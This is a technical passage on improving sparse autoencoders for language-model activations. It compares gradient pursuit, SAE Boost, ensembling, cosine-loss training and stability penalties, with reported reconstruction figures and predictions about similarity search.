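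In real SAEs, the gain is small. Engels and colleagues applied gradient pursuit to Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using the same number of latents per activation as the encoder. This reduced the total FVU by 3–5%. An FVU of 25% would fall to about 24% if that is a relative change, or to 20–22% if it is in percentage points.

The nonlinear FVU hardly changed, so nearly all the improvement was in the linear error. Engels and colleagues suggest that pursuit corrects easy mistakes such as shrinkage. However, *Resurrecting the Salmon* found almost no overall shrinkage in Gemma Scope, so pursuit may instead be correcting latents whose values are individually too high or too low.

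Pursuit can't add a direction that the SAE lacks. In the worked example, prompts A and B still get identical reconstructions. Prompt B's third coordinate is −1, and no combination of latents can produce a negative value there, because latent values can't be negative and no latent's direction has a negative third coordinate.

Gradient pursuit can also make codes less stable. For prompt C, latents 3 and 4 tie to be chosen first. A tiny change in the activation could cause latent 4 to be chosen, and the code would then contain latents 1 and 4 instead of 2 and 3. The two codes are 4.1 apart, although their reconstructions are almost the same. Gradient pursuit is therefore mainly a way to improve the average reconstruction.

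Speed is another limit. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared the latents chosen by a trained encoder with those chosen by orthogonal matching pursuit. In an SAE with very sparse connections, about 82% of the latents were the same, and pursuit was 2.6 times slower. With an ordinary dense SAE, pursuit was about 11,000 times slower. That slowdown may be acceptable for a few hundred prompts, but not for a large search index.

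### Training a second SAE on the error

If the SAE lacks latents for a subject, the direct remedy is to add some. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAE Boost, which leaves the original SAE unchanged and trains a small second one on text from a single domain. The second SAE takes the activation x as input and is trained to predict the first SAE's error e. The new reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs. The second decoder has no constant offset, so it adds nothing when none of its latents is active.

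In the main experiments, the second SAE had 1,024 latents, with about five active on text from its domain. Koriagin and colleagues trained each second SAE on a billion tokens. They used their own SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B and a public one for Llama 3.1 8B. The table lists FVU, calculated from their explained variance figures.

| Text | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
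| General web text | 28.1% | 28.1–28.3% | 32.8% | 32.4–32.9% |
| UN debates | 30.7% | 22.6% | 33.2% | 24.4% |
| Chemistry | 42.9% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 29.8% |
| Russian | 54.5% | 27.5% | 34.3% | 28.7% |

The largest gain was for Japanese in Qwen, where the FVU fell from 65.2% to 30.5%. The new latents seem to represent directions that the first SAE lacked. They were less similar to existing latents than those added by two other methods were. For example, the existing latent closest to a new one about hydrogen chemistry was about personal relationships.

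These figures imply that an ordinary SAE makes specialised prompts look too similar. Suppose two Russian prompts are 10 apart in Qwen, and so are two general English prompts. If the token FVUs apply to the prompt vectors and the cross terms are zero, the reconstructions are about 6.7 apart for the Russian pair and 8.5 for the English pair. Adding the second SAE makes both distances about 8.5. SAE Boost would therefore recover differences within a domain and make distances from different domains more comparable. Koriagin and colleagues did not measure distances, so this is a prediction.

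The second SAE needs enough training. When trained on fewer than 100 million tokens, it could reduce explained variance on general text by up to 31%, but after 200 million tokens the effect was below 1%. This is a reason to check general text as well as the target domain.

When all the prompts come from one domain, retraining the whole SAE may be better. Koriagin and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen SAE on chemistry and got an FVU of 16.3% on chemistry text, compared with 28.4% for SAE Boost. They reject this method because the FVU on general text rose to 55.2%, but that doesn't matter if you compare only chemistry prompts.

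The same principle can reduce errors on general text. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) trained eight SAEs in sequence on Gemma 2 2B, each to reconstruct what the previous ones had left over. Together they left 0.5% of the variance unexplained, compared with 5.2% for one wide SAE with the same number of latents and similar sparsity. These figures include PC1, so the share of content left out may be higher. The combined code is also harder to read because it has many more active latents than the code from any one of the eight SAEs.

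### Training for cosine similarity

An SAE for similarity search doesn't need to reproduce the length of a vector if the search uses only cosine similarity. CompresSAE, which Kasalický, Spišák and colleagues (2025), in *The Future is Sparse*, developed for recommender systems, therefore replaces squared error with the cosine distance

L = 1 − (x·r) / (‖x‖‖r‖)

It rescales each input to length one and keeps the 32 of the code's 4,096 entries with the largest absolute values. Unlike the SAEs described so far, it allows negative entries. Storing the 32 values and their positions takes a twelfth of the space of the original 768 numbers.

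Kasalický and colleagues tested it on embeddings of media items, with about 8.5 million users for each version of the system. Searching with the compressed codes gave a click-through rate 1.35% lower than searching with the full embeddings, and 1.52% higher than searching with embeddings of the same size from Matryoshka, a method for training embeddings that can be shortened. Click-through rate is only indirect evidence that compression preserves rankings, because other parts of the system also affect what users see. In offline tests, comparing the reconstructions worked better than comparing the codes, as expected if the angles between latents matter.

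*From Knots to Knobs* (Spišák, Peška and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of the training loss more directly, using SAEs with 32 active latents inside a film recommender called ELSA. When the SAEs were trained with squared error, the recommender kept 95% of its original recall (the share of relevant films that appear in the top 20) and 94% of a score that also rewards ranking them higher. With cosine loss, it kept 97% of both, although the average cosine similarity between vectors and their reconstructions rose only from 90% to 91%.

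The loss has to match how the system uses its vectors. In MultVAE, another recommender, Euclidean distances matter as well as directions, and cosine loss made the recommendations much worse. Cosine loss does not constrain the length of the reconstruction, so the error term and the Euclidean reconstruction distance are meaningless unless one rescales the vectors first.

A further problem is that language-model activations may share a large component regardless of the text. If this component held 75% of each activation's squared length, an SAE that reproduced only this component would have a cosine similarity of 0.87 with every activation but lose every difference between prompts. Subtracting the mean, and PC1 where necessary, before training would avoid this. None of these recommender experiments used language-model activations, so they did not test how well the method would preserve rankings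 of prompts.

Cosine loss improves the average score that matters for a particular kind of search, just as Deshpande's decoder-preserving SAEs improve the average accuracy of readouts. Cosine loss doesn't target missed directions or unstable codes.

### Making codes more repeatable

Unstable codes need different remedies, which have been tested more across training runs than across prompts. Delisle and Tan added a small penalty on the sum of latent values to a TopK SAE for GPT-2. The share of the 50 most important latents that recurred in another run rose from 6% to 95%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. Many groups of latents could rebuild PC1, and the penalty favours those that point more directly along it because they need smaller values.

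Another approach is to average the reconstructions of several SAEs trained with different seeds. Gadgil and colleagues did this with eight SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They scored stability by finding each latent's most similar counterpart in other runs and averaging the cosine similarities. The averaged SAEs scored 0.63 and left 2.6% of the variance unexplained, while one wide SAE scored 0.27 and left 5.2% unexplained. In two smaller models, averaging also improved stability but left more variance unexplained than the wide SAE did.

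Averaging should also shrink the jumps that occur when a feature crosses a threshold. In the earlier example, a threshold turned a difference of 0.2 between two prompts into one of 2.6. Suppose eight SAEs represent this feature, and only one has its threshold between the two prompts' values, while the other seven keep both values. The average difference is then (7 × 0.2 + 2.6)/8, or 0.5. If this happens in practice, averaging should reduce the error share more for paraphrases than for random pairs. The measurement procedure could test this prediction.
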